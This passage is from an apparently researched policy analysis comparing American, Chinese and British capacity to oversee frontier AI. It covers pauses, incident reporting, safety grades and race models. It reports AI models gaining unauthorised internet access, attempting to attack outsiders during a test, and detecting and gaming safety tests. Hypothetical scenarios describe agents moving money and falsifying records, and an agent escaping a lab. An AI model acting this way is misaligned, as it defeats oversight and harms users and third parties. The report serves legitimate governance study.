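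In September, the leaders of several large tech companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on AI development. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". An auditor who reports to the board could find more than a government tester with a few weeks' access, but the company chooses the auditor and can apparently leave the accord without a legal penalty. The companies were already taking some of the promised measures.

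Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also works by agreement with developers. Its strength is the quality and range of its testing, which covers alignment as well as dangerous abilities. CAISI runs some of its evaluations on Inspect, a testing program the British institute created, which is good evidence that other experts value the British institute's work. The two bodies also test models together. Britain therefore has more influence over how governments test AI than one would expect from its small share of frontier development.

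Of the three countries, only China has a general legal requirement for an official assessment before release, and much of that assessment concerns content. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had started building a set of safety tests, partly because of concerns about leaks of private data and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as true. A model could avoid both faults and still hide a dangerous ability.

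Catastrophic risks get more attention from Chinese researchers than they do in the registration rules. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI issued version 2.0 of their risk framework in July 2026, but developers do not have to follow it. China has no single counterpart to the British institute. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing and the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies formed in 2025, each do some of the same work. It is unclear how much access either has to companies' unreleased models.

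### Who can stop or delay a model?

The best evidence that anyone can stop frontier development comes from American companies. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training in August 2026. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that frontier training now ran without live internet access and a central system could stop a running job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

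OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September. Reuters identified it as GPT-6.1 Astra and said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The halt shows that OpenAI acted on a poor test result, whereas a safety framework shows only what a company intends to do.

Anthropic announced its own delay at the end of November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also suspended general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would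 postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

In each case, the people who decided to stop also had the power to start again, and their companies lose money when they wait. The pauses could still be sincere, but they show only that American companies can stop. The United States has not shown that its government can stop a company that wants to continue. Trump said on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle" the technology.

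China's position is almost the reverse. The state can legally refuse a model, but there is no well-documented case of officials refusing one because of a dangerous ability. Under Tran's rule, an assessor should record this power as unresolved rather than absent. The best-known Chinese delay was a company's decision. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing its GLM-5.3 model, while vetted security partners examined it.

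The British institute can warn a developer and publish what it finds, but it was not set up as a regulator. British regulators may be able to restrict particular uses of AI, such as in hospitals or banks. That would protect some British users, but it wouldn't make a company in California change its model.

### What happens after an incident?

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop in May, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Sharing helps everyone learn, but a company can usually choose what to share, whereas a reporting duty specifies what it must tell officials.

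American practice relies heavily on companies' willingness to share information. California's law requires reporting, but federal planning was at an early stage in May, when *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) was still "sketching the problem space". By the autumn, according to NIST, the federal centre had published recommended practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. That is quick for a government body, and the topic suggests that officials had noticed that the summer's incidents took place at those stages.

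The emergency guidelines China issued in 2025 give it a more complete plan on paper than the United States has. An American official would have to improvise much of what they cover. But the guidelines are not binding, and an assessor would want to see the record of an exercise, including what went wrong.

Britain has publicly investigated at least one serious incident, the attempt by Anthropic's Mythos 5 to attack outsiders during a test in July. It could do this because its AI Security Institute had run the test. The episode doesn't show that a British hospital or bank would report a similar problem, or that the institute would get the developer's records if one were reported.

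In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese wrote "AI". The channel will be useful only if each government knows what has happened inside its own companies.

### How fast do findings change practice?

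OpenAI provides the clearest American timeline. By November, about six months after the first sign of its agents' unauthorised activity and four months after the diagnosis, it had described new limits on internet access and a faster way to halt jobs. The September pause complicates this record. A research model gained internet access two months after the diagnosis, so any changes OpenAI made over the summer had evidently not solved the problem.

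For China, the only public evidence comes from foreigners' tests of successive models, and it is mixed. CAISI reported on 8 July that GLM-5.2 never refused when given ten tasks that involved developing cyberattacks, but that it refused most openly malicious requests and resisted publicly known hijacking attacks well. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests.

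The two studies used different methods, so they don't show whether the safeguards improved. They do suggest that a published warning was not enough to fix the weakness in the next model. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI's earlier result is consistent with theirs. Z.ai had barely five weeks to respond between the report and the new model, and it had no duty to act on an American test.

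Britain's record depends on what Anthropic did after the July incident, because the institute found a serious fault but Britain could not have forced Anthropic to fix it. Anthropic may have fixed it, but this is uncertain because the later models were aware of being tested.

### How do the companies compare?

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has experts grade leading developers on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas.

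| Company | Country | Score (out of 4.3) | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, American-owned | 2.01 | C | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F | F | D |
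| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F | F | D |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

If Google DeepMind counts as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. That gap of about one point is smaller than the two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI, so a user learns more from knowing which company made a model than from knowing which country it came from. For example, xAI has a lower grade than Z.ai, even though American companies score higher on average.

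The companies' grades for existential safety matter more than their overall ranking. Of the areas graded, existential safety is the closest to the problem of keeping very capable AI under control. No company scored above D+ in it, so a country could have the world's best-graded developer and still be badly prepared.

The table lists no separate British company, which shows the limit of comparing countries through their developers. The grades also do not measure how well CAISI, Chinese regulators or the British institute do their jobs.

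### Disclosure bias

Companies that publish their failures can look more dangerous than companies that keep quiet. This disclosure bias affects any comparison based on public incidents. The number of known incidents is the number that happened, multiplied by the share noticed and the share of those published. If one country has 20 incidents, notices 80% of them and publishes all of those, the public hears of 16. If another has 40, notices half and publishes a tenth of those, the public hears of two. The second country seems eight times safer, although it had twice as many incidents.

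Something like this may have happened in 2026. Anthropic disclosed the four break-ins by its models between July and September, and OpenAI disclosed its incident. The British institute published an account of a test that went wrong under its supervision, which embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic. Ranking countries by the number of these reports would put the United States and Britain near the bottom.

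The summer's incidents also involved a Chinese model, but apparently its developer was not the one who reported it. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article, credited the revelations to OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers. The case the researchers revealed seems to have involved Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

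Chinese developers also publish few safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study in which the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. It found published results for 31 models, only nine of which had results available by launch. This evidence is weak because the total goes back to 2021 and counts every release equally, and the companies may have done other tests privately. Without a matching American figure, the study also can't show how large the difference between the countries is.

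A company that discloses little may appear to have a better incident record, but it gets a lower grade in an index that gives credit for published documents. The Future of Life Institute's index has a category for information sharing, but removing it would barely narrow the gap between Anthropic and Z.ai. If the letter grades for the six areas are converted to numbers and weighted equally, Anthropic leads by about 2.0 points with that category and 1.9 without it. Graders also need documents to judge the other areas, so removing the category would probably leave some of the bias against companies that publish little.

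An assessor can reduce disclosure bias by recording how thoroughly each company searched for incidents. Anthropic's first search found one case for every 47,000 records. If a Chinese company said it had searched 100,000 similar records and found no cases, that would be useful evidence of safety, but a statement only that it knew of no incidents would be very weak evidence. The assessor can also run the same test on every country's models, so that the result doesn't depend on what companies choose to disclose.

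### Trends, asymmetries and uncertainties

Companies have weakened their written safety promises, but pauses have become more common. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that the largest developers had weakened important safety commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came later. American safety capacity would therefore appear to be falling if measured by policies but rising if measured by decisions. The decisions are better evidence, but several followed alarming incidents, and companies may lose interest in pausing if a year passes without another.

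Chinese models have improved quickly in both ability and cost. When CAISI first tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found that they performed worse and cost more than American ones. By the following spring, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. Cheap, capable models attract users in other countries, including Britain, whose regulators may have even less contact with Chinese companies than with American ones.

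Chinese models are also becoming harder to test. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months they went from almost never detecting a test to detecting tests nearly as often as American models do.

The most important difference is in how companies release their models. The strongest American models run on their developers' computers, so a developer can change or withdraw them. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make the model work and run a copy. This makes oversight easier, because CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Z.ai. But Z.ai can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so control is much harder.

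When CAISI compared safeguards, it tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 from the downloaded files. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's online service might have given different results. The comparison is a fair guide to the risk from criminals who run their own copy of the model, but a less fair judgment of how carefully Z.ai runs its service.

Britain's advantage is that its institute has few national champions to protect, so other countries may find its judgments more credible than CAISI's. But the institute depends on American companies for access, so it might hesitate to offend them. Its account of the July incident suggests it has not been too timid so far.

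Much remains uncertain. NIST's description of the American centre, CAISI, does not give its number of staff, and testing agreements are of little use without enough people to run the tests. Outsiders do not know what Chinese inspectors find in private, and no one knows whether an American company would pause if a rival were a month from overtaking it. Evidence that Beijing had refused a model because of a dangerous ability would considerably raise the estimate of China's capacity to control AI. The estimate for the United States should fall if an American developer released a model after CAISI had privately warned it not to.

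### A serious incident with a domestic model

In the first scenario, an AI agent that handles payments for thousands of businesses starts moving money without permission and leaves false records. The country has to notice the problem, understand it, stop the agent and keep payments moving without it.

If the agent runs on an American developer's computers, the developer can stop it quickly after deciding to do so. OpenAI's 35-second system shows that this is technically possible, although cutting off thousands of customers is a much harder decision than halting a research job. Delay is more likely before that decision, while the developer works out what the agent has done. OpenAI needed about two months to do this for its own agents, and false records would make it harder. If the developer insisted that nothing was wrong, the federal centre could offer to investigate but has no listed power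 to switch the agent off. California's 24-hour reporting rule would not apply either, because lost money does not pose an imminent risk of death.

In China, officials would have emergency guidelines to follow and could probably put more pressure on the developer. But they would first have to learn about the fault, and an employee might be afraid to report one that would embarrass the company or a local official. Little is known about how well the reporting system handles such cases. If businesses were running their own copies of an open-weight model, officials would have to reach every operator as well as the developer.

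In Britain the agent would probably use an American model, so only the businesses and banks that had adopted it would be domestic. The AI Security Institute could help work out what went wrong, perhaps better than any other government body. The banks could disconnect the agent, but they would need the developer to repair the model. The losses would depend largely on whether the banks had practised working without the agent.

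The United States is probably best placed to fix a fault if the developer recognises it and cooperates. China may be better placed if the developer refuses, provided officials know about the fault. Britain's testers could matter most when nobody understands the cause, but Britain would still need someone else to fix the fault.

### A dangerous ability in an openly released model

The second scenario has already partly happened. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that also has strong cyberattack abilities, followed within five months.

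| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits access to it |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, with access for trusted partners |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes the model for anyone to download |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own tests |

Sources differ on how dangerous GLM-5.3 is. Fasano and colleagues think it significantly increases what attackers can do, though they accept that it also helps defenders. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports a test by Irregular, a security research firm whose stake in Z.ai's failure, if any, is less obvious than Anthropic's. The model completed three of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model,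 but the model never completed the other ten attacks.

Before publication, China had the strongest position because Z.ai is a Chinese company and Chinese officials could have told it to wait. Z.ai did wait for two weeks, but it is unclear whether officials played any part in that decision. Registration rules written for online services also don't fit well with a file that people download and run themselves.

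The United States and Britain could only test Kimi K3 and warn people about it, though they can do this quickly. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish it for download by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline. They found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack, and it completed all the steps in one of ten attempts.

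The test was partly reassuring because Kimi K3 was well behind the best models. If it had been ahead of them, the institutes would have had four days to persuade a foreign company to change its plans. They had less chance to influence the release of GLM-5.3, because CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after anyone could download the model.

After publication, none of the three countries could control the model. CAISI notes that people who run their own copy can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. Each country's useful capacity is then how quickly its hospitals, banks and software companies can repair their systems. The United States' lead in capability gave it an advantage here. According to Fasano and colleagues, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before similar models became widely available.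 But those weaknesses still had to be repaired, and a British hospital benefits only if it installs the repairs.

If the open model came from an American company instead, CAISI would probably see it earlier, under a testing agreement, but would have no listed power to stop its release. Once it was released, Chinese testers could download it as easily as CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, but Chinese officials could only issue a warning.

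## Is AI safety capacity an advantage over rivals or a shared good?

Net assessment usually treats a rival's weakness as an opportunity. That made sense for Soviet air defences, because a gap in them exposed only the Soviet Union. But if either China or the United States lost control of its most capable AI, the damage could reach the other. Some kinds of safety capacity still give a country an edge, mainly those that help it recover when AI goes wrong. Other kinds, such as preventing a dangerous system from escaping, protect everyone, and a country gains much less from being the only one good at them.

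### The case for treating safety as an advantage

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country could lose the race to develop advanced AI and still come out ahead by handling AI accidents better. The RAND paper divides the competition into five races:

- to develop AGI
- to use AI throughout the economy
- to dominate the world market for AI
- to use AI for military and intelligence work
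- to avoid a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a large-scale disaster.

Jackson expects the winner of the race to develop AGI to receive benefits over many years, along with accidents, misuse and disruption, whereas public debate mostly treats winning as a one-time gain. He bases his expectation of accidents on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are "normal" in complex, tightly connected systems because failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. The value of winning therefore depends on how much benefit is left after subtracting the harm.

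Jackson describes four futures, ranging from a large net benefit to a large net cost. For the middle two, he charts a winner and a runner-up that starts later but has 5% lower costs. The table applies that 5% to all four futures. Its numbers are invented, with both countries getting benefits of 10 a year and the runner-up starting five years after the winner.

| Future | Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net | Runner-up's yearly net | When the runner-up draws level |
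|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | 2 | 8 | 8.1 | After 405 years |
| Small net benefit | 9 | 1 | 1.45 | After about 16 years |
| Small net cost | 10.2 | −0.2 | 0.31 | Ahead from the start |
| Large net cost | 20 | −10 | −9 | Ahead from the start, but losing heavily |

In the second future, the winner is 5 ahead by the time the runner-up starts. The runner-up then gains 0.45 a year more than the winner, so it catches up after about 11 years, or 16 years after the winner started. A 5% cut in losses from accidents has such a large effect because those losses almost cancel out the benefits. When accidents do little damage, as in the first future, the same 5% cut makes almost no difference and the head start decides the contest.

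According to Jackson, America's AI Action Plan and China's latest five-year plan both include measures to manage AI risks, but neither treats these measures as a source of national advantage. He thinks they are missing an opportunity, partly because many of the measures would not slow AI development. For instance, a company can limit how many orders an AI agent places in an hour, and a power company can keep manual controls that work without AI.

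### What the result depends on

Jackson held costs constant for simplicity, but countries can learn. Suppose the winner copies the runner-up's methods after ten years and cuts its costs to 8.55. By then the winner has gained 10 and the runner-up 7.25. After that, both gain 1.45 a year, so the runner-up never catches up.

The benefits also have to be equal. If an early start brings in more customers and raises the winner's benefits by 5%, to 10.5, the winner nets 1.5 a year and stays ahead for good. But early development is expensive. If the winner had to spend 5 more than the runner-up to get there first, the two would be level on the day the runner-up started.

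This arithmetic doesn't matter if the winner can use its head start to shut the others out. Jackson sets aside futures in which the first country gains a huge and lasting advantage, and also leaves out attempts by rivals to sabotage the winner. His argument is a good reason to invest in resilience in case one of the middle futures occurs, but it isn't evidence that one will.

### When the damage crosses borders

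Jackson mentions in a note that a runner-up may suffer from the winner's accidents before it gets any benefit from its own AI. If those accidents set the runner-up back by 1 a year for five years, it starts 10 behind instead of 5, and in the second future it takes about 27 years instead of 16 to catch up.

Software failures already spread this way. In 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for American companies and about $13 billion worldwide, so more than half the damage probably fell outside the United States. An AI agent with access to as many computers could cause a similar failure, though AI did not cause this one.

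Manual controls and limits on agents are a real advantage for a country because they help it wherever a fault began. They would be much less useful against a catastrophe that no country could withstand. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three hoped to gain. Each company keeps the full benefit of arriving sooner but counts only its own share of the extra danger. In the paper's main example, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting the share of computing power that goes to research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates of the real risk.

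The same example shows how little one careful developer can reduce the overall risk. If the three companies contribute equally to the 75% risk, each has about a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe. Making one of them perfectly safe lowers the combined risk only to 60%, provided the other two don't change. Similarly, a country with perfect safety at home would still face all of the danger from its rival.

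### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple game to explain why two countries might race even if both would be safer going slowly. The countries choose at the same time between a careful pace and a faster one that gives less attention to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first, and it receives a payoff *A* while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls below one half, to *x*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as loss of control or war.

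Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place is worth 20. Against a rival that races, a country has a 20% chance of winning if it is careful and a 50% chance if it races too. Racing is then worth an extra 0.3 × 80, or 24, before subtracting the shared harm.

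| What the countries do | American payoff if the shared harm is 10 | American payoff if the shared harm is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| Only the United States races | 74 | 44 |
| Only China races | 26 | −4 |
| Both race | 50 | 20 |

If the harm is 10, the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being careful. If the harm is 40, each country prefers to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, and to race if it expects its rival to race. This is a coordination game, in which either both being careful or both racing can last. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared belief in the danger makes cooperation possible, but each country still needs a way to check what the other is doing.

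If, as Jackson argues, good risk management lets a country do well from second place, *B* rises in this model. With second place worth 80 instead of 20, the gain from racing falls to 6, which is less than even the smaller harm of 10. Two countries that were confident of using AI safely after coming second would therefore have less reason to race, so a competitive advantage in resilience could make cooperation easier.

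The model also assumes that the countries agree about the size of the danger. If American officials put the shared harm at 40 and Chinese officials put it at 10, China will race whatever the United States does, so the United States will race too, even though it would have preferred restraint. American officials would then gain more by showing China convincing evidence of the danger than by keeping it secret.

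Other important simplifications are that one country racing does as much harm as two, that both countries suffer equally, and that governments decide how fast their companies go. In the United States, at least, the companies mostly decide that themselves. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that unequal costs, private information or additional players could change the result.

### Competing and cooperating at once

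CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) lists loss of control as one of five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. The others are economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political effects. CNAS expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in "constant tension", and advises governments to manage that tension rather than choose between the two.

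CNAS's recommendations show how difficult that would be. It wants the United States to open diplomatic channels with China about AI, but also to stop US technology from helping Chinese AI, rehearse when it might intervene to prevent China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal AGI if China gets it first. Chinese officials are unlikely to describe a fault in their best system to a government that is planning to steal it. If the stolen model had hidden misalignment, the United States would also lack the developers who might know how to find it.

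Some Chinese scholars put more weight on cooperation. Two researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy make the case in essays collected by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Xiao Qian argues that neither country alone can manage risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. He accepts that military secrecy limits what they can do together, and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, including the loss of control over advanced AI.

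Xiao also warns that a government could mistake another country's malfunction for an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and breaks into an American power company. Unless Chinese officials can quickly trace the agent and prove that nobody sent it, American officials will have to guess whether it was an attack, and the two countries could end up in a needless conflict. Better Chinese oversight would be good for the United States in this case, even though it would be a Chinese strength.

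Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset but makes no equally specific demand of Beijing, such as publishing more safety tests. China would also benefit if a less competitive mood led to looser American controls on chips. But neither point makes the argument about malfunctions wrong, and an American who wanted to keep the chip controls could still accept it.

### Does a lead make caution affordable?

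Anthropic argues that democracies need a large lead to develop AI responsibly, and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also thinks talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed while the United States is far ahead.

Some evidence supports the point about competitive pressure. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax safeguards if competitors did. He also noted that outside testing before a release lasted from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. A delay like Anthropic's six weeks in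 late 2026 is easier for a company to accept if its nearest rival is a year behind.

However, that rival may well be American. A two-year lead over China would not relieve the competitive pressure between OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gan's model produces a dangerous race without any foreign competitor. A national lead gives companies time, but something else has to ensure that they use it for safety.

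When one country takes the lead, its rival may become less careful because it is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a game in which each player repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

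The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and that players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead.

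This supports Anthropic's argument if the leader is the main concern, but weakens it if the follower is. The evidence is weak in both cases. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the researchers had not planned to test it. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a country that loses control of AI could harm everyone. Still, anyone who wants a large American lead for the sake of safety should explain what would persuade a country two years behind to slow down.

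### Could an assessment start a race?

An assessment can change the competition it describes, because officials act on what they believe about a rival. In the same collection as Brundage's essay, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on leaders' beliefs about AI, whether accurate or not. A government might attack a rival's AI project because it wrongly thinks the project is about to succeed.

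RAND's game shows how an assessment could start a race by mistake. If the shared harm is 40 and American officials think there is a 30% chance that China is racing, staying careful is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−4), or 40.8, and racing is worth 0.7 × 44 + 0.3 × 20, or 36.8, so they stay careful. If an alarming assessment then raises their estimate to 50%, staying careful is worth 28 and racing is worth 32, so they race. Chinese officials who notice have good reason to race too, even if they had been careful until then, and the assessment comes true because American officials believed it.

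Critics think American policy has already moved in this direction. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a concern in 2021 and 2022 with preventing the misuse of advanced AI in general narrowed to a concern with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would promote secrecy and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. Officials might also come to accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

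Keeping assessments secret, or not making them, would not solve the problem. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, argues that the most dangerous time is a long period when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. She favours moving quickly but openly, with measures such as tracking computing power so that countries can check each other's progress. Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous, but Kreps's point about uncertainty holds at any pace. In the example above, an accurate assessment that lowered the estimate from 50% to 30% would have stopped the United States from racing.

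### What can rivals safely share?

In the early 1960s, the United States helped a rival with safety by sharing basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons without making the weapons more powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

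AI safety techniques are often hard to separate from techniques that improve capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made models better behaved but also much more useful. A method that made a rival's military AI follow orders more reliably could reduce the risk of an accident but increase the threat from deliberate use.

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of sharing safety work with a rival. The work could advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in a jointly built tool. They think verification and common protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't rule out sharing those too.

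| Area | What countries could share | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check how much computing power a developer has used | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, or standards for protecting models from theft | A country might shape the standards to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Software and computing power for safety research | The rival could use them to build more capable AI |
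| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons | The tests might reveal secret knowledge about weapons |

Whether a country can safely share its safety work with rivals depends more on the details than on the category of work. A country can share a general testing program like Britain's Inspect without giving away secrets, even though it counts as infrastructure. Verification can be risky if one side hides a way to cheat in it, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it openly and paying people who find flaws. Another precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew roughly what the other would see.

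Warnings are probably the easiest thing to share. An American company that finds its agents falsifying records can tell Chinese developers what to look for without explaining how it trained the model. Advice on recovery is also fairly safe to share, since knowing how to run a hospital without AI doesn't help anyone build a better model. A country that shared these would give up some of the advantage Jackson describes, but fewer accidents would spread to it from abroad.

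### How to report a rival's weakness

An assessor should say who each weakness would hurt as well as who could exploit it. For example, American companies could win customers by pointing out that Chinese developers can't withdraw their open-weight models. But criminals could also use downloaded copies of those models to attack American hospitals. A Chinese assessor should apply the same test to Washington's inability to stop an American developer. That inability might help Chinese diplomats argue for state control of AI, but it would also leave China exposed if an American system escaped.

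The competitive strategies of the 1980s, which aimed to exploit a rival's lasting weaknesses, would therefore be a poor model for some parts of AI safety. Competing for customers by being more reliable makes sense, but encouraging a rival to spend less on controlling its most dangerous systems would be reckless, even if it made the rival's AI industry less successful.

A country's lead can also grow while its own safety work gets worse. Suppose American developers fix 60% of the serious faults that testers find and Chinese developers fix 40%. If those figures fall to 50% and 20% a year later, the American lead has grown from 20 to 30 points, even though developers in both countries are fixing a smaller share of faults. The KGB's VRYAN model had a similar defect, because it measured Soviet power only relative to American power. Assessors should report each country's level and trend alongside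 the gap.

Assessors should also expect the rival to read what they publish, as Chinese officers read Marshall. They could say publicly that a kind of safeguard often fails, so that developers everywhere can check for the problem, but keep the method of breaking it secret until developers have had time to fix their safeguards.
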